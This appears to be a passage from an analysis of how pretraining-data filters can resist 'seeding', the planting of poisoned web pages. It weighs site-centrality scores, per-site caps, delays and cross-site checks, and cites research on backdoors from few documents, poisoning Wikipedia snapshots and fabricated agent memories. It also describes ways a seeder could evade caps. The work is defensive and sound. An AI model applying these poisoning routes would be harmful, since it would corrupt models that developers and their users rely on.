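WebGraphMix, the method in *Hubs or Fringes* (June 2026), combines page scores with a different kind of site score, called betweenness. A host's betweenness is higher the more often it lies on the shortest chain of links between two other hosts. Every page inherits its host's score. The method takes half of the training text from central hosts and half from peripheral ones.

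In the combined version, pages for the central half are ranked by betweenness multiplied by the page score from Li and colleagues' classifier. For the peripheral half, the method divides betweenness by the page score and takes the lowest results, which favours good pages on hosts that few paths run through. Models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on about 28 billion tokens, had these average scores on 23 tasks:

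| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% |
| Betweenness alone | 41.4% |
| Page score alone | 42.3% |
| Both | 43.8% |

The 43.8% is the best result from 18 combinations, so the gain is probably smaller than it looks. All 18 beat page scores alone by at least half a point, but they share one baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would make them all look better than they are. With a smaller model of about 400 million parameters, multiplying and dividing the scores gave no gain over page scores, while adding and subtracting them gained 0.6 points.

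The published formula is also puzzling. Before combining the scores, it converts each score s to exp(s − highest s). The highest betweenness score is about 0.2 and most hosts are below 0.00001, so nearly every host would have a converted score of about 0.82, and betweenness would barely affect the ranking of most pages. Either the description leaves out a step or some of the gain has another cause.

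Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, found a similar benefit from grouping pages by topic and format instead of by site. They set how much text to take from each group, which in effect gave each group its own threshold. A model trained on the resulting data averaged 56.2% on nine tasks, compared with 54.2% when a single FineWeb-Edu threshold was used.

Both results suggest that information about a group can supplement page scores. Neither is evidence that it protects against seeding. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia are among the most central hosts, and almost anyone can post there.

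### Limits on pages per site

A fluent seeded page on a good site passes every design in the table, so stopping it requires information other than quality scores. Closer screening of the text also has limits. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that none of 11 data-level defences reliably neutralised, even when another model paraphrased every sample.

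Developers can also cap how many pages each site contributes. Suppose 1,000 good pages and 400 seeded ones from the same site pass the filter. If the developer keeps 500 of them at random, about 143 will be seeded, fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Keeping the 500 highest-scoring pages instead would remove all the seeded pages if they scored worst but keep all 400 if they scored best, so a random draw is safer against a seeder who writes well.

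A cap on the number of pages used from each site doesn't affect small honest sites. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages and 14.7 million with fewer, so a cap of 1,000 would affect about one site in 800. But those few sites hold a large share of the text, and the cap would exclude some pages from any honest site that grew past it.

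Common Crawl fetches only part of many hosts and doesn't choose hosts by quality, so it can miss good pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* estimates that one crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it already had. About 62% of these were on 6.5% of hosts. The missing pages came disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages on each host are as good as the fetched ones.

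A seeder can get around a cap by opening more sites, such as hundreds of free blogs if the cap applies to each host. If the cap applies to each registered domain instead, thousands of honest bloggers on the same service have to compete for a limited number of places.

### Separate scores for sections and crawls

Scoring each section or crawl separately prevents a new batch of pages from benefiting from the reputation of the rest of the site. This mainly hurts honest sites that are small or changing, because each score is then based on fewer pages.

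Suppose the retired teacher adds a section on beekeeping with three pages that average 3.5. With an ICC of 0.5 and a web average of 1.2, the section's shrunk score is 2.93, and all three pages fail under the minimum rule. Shrinking toward the gardening site's average would let them pass, but it would also raise the score of a new seeded section. Until the beekeeping section has more pages, the developer could leave it unscored and judge its pages individually.

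Search Engine Land quotes Google's Danny Sullivan arguing that a search engine shouldn't hold a small site to the rule "you started here, so you can never go there". A filter that flags every change of subject as suspicious would impose roughly that rule.

Redesigns cause a similar problem, because articles moved to new addresses may look like a new section with no history. Google warns that moving penalised pages to another folder or host within the same site may count as an attempt to evade its policy. A training filter can't easily determine why a site moved its pages, but it could match old text by its MinHash fingerprint and keep the text's earlier score.

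### Waiting before trusting new text

Email filters sometimes make new senders wait. *Newly registered domains* (Branagh, 2016) describes a blocklist from Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, that lists newly registered and previously dormant domains for 24 hours. Spamhaus' *Premium Feeds* still gives the same period. In a testimonial on the vendor's own site, a British email security company reported that the list cut the spam needing a full content scan by about a third. The delay also affects honest senders, and Spam Resource (2023) describes mail servers rejecting messages from a new domain because of the list.

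A day's delay may be enough for email because spammers often use a domain as soon as they register it. A seeder can wait much longer, so a delay is useful mainly if somebody checks the text in the meantime. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, if nothing else stopped them. The paper proposes holding each snapshot for a while and then applying corrections from trusted moderators. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

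Wikipedia already keeps new articles out of search engines by default until they are 90 days old, according to its page on controlling search engine indexing. Most websites have no team of editors comparable to Wikipedia's. A post that is still on a moderated forum after six months has probably survived some scrutiny, unlike a post on a seeder's own site.

The delay also harms honest sites. A developer who requires a page to appear in two crawls would lose many pages on small sites, which crawlers may visit only once. New sites would miss one generation of models, and all models would know less about recent events.

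A milder option is to give new text less weight instead of excluding it, but a small reduction may achieve little. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested an AI agent that looks up stored memories while answering. When 1.2% of the memories were fabricated, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Ranking memories partly by the trustworthiness of their source raised accuracy to 31.7% when trust had a weight of 0.15, and to 47.5% when it had a weight of 0.35. Trust ratings also helped in a second test, where about 94% of the memories marked as untrusted were harmless. This is encouraging because most new web pages are also harmless, but looking up memories is quite different from training on text.

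### Checking claims across sites

A developer could also check whether a claim appears on many sites, but agreement is not a reliable sign that the claim is trustworthy. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* suggests trusting some content only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control a lot of them. This rule would penalize small sites that publish original material. If the retired teacher is the only person who has written about a rare local apple, no other site can confirm the information. But a seeder with a network of sites can pass by publishing the same claim on enough of them.

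The reverse check treats sudden agreement as suspicious, so it would flag clumsy networks, but also local newspapers that carry the same agency story and small shops that repeat a manufacturer's safety notice. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) studied systems that look up documents while answering. They found that even a trained classifier could not tell coordinated uploads from honest ones on the same niche topic before anyone had searched for them.

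Lists of known propaganda sites are not enough to find coordinated claims. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), people read 2,183 search results in nine languages, checked each against a particular pro-Kremlin narrative, and marked 388 as supporting it. A blocklist missed most of these, partly because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, while smaller models often confused discussing a narrative with supporting it. A filter with that weakness would remove honest reporting and fact-checks.

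Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues faced this problem when they built a model for 34 European languages (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). After removing blocklisted sites, they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian text. They sorted the Russian pages into 200 topic groups and dropped every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of Russian documents. Such a broad rule works without identifying individual propaganda pages, but it would also remove a small museum's honest account of a local battle.
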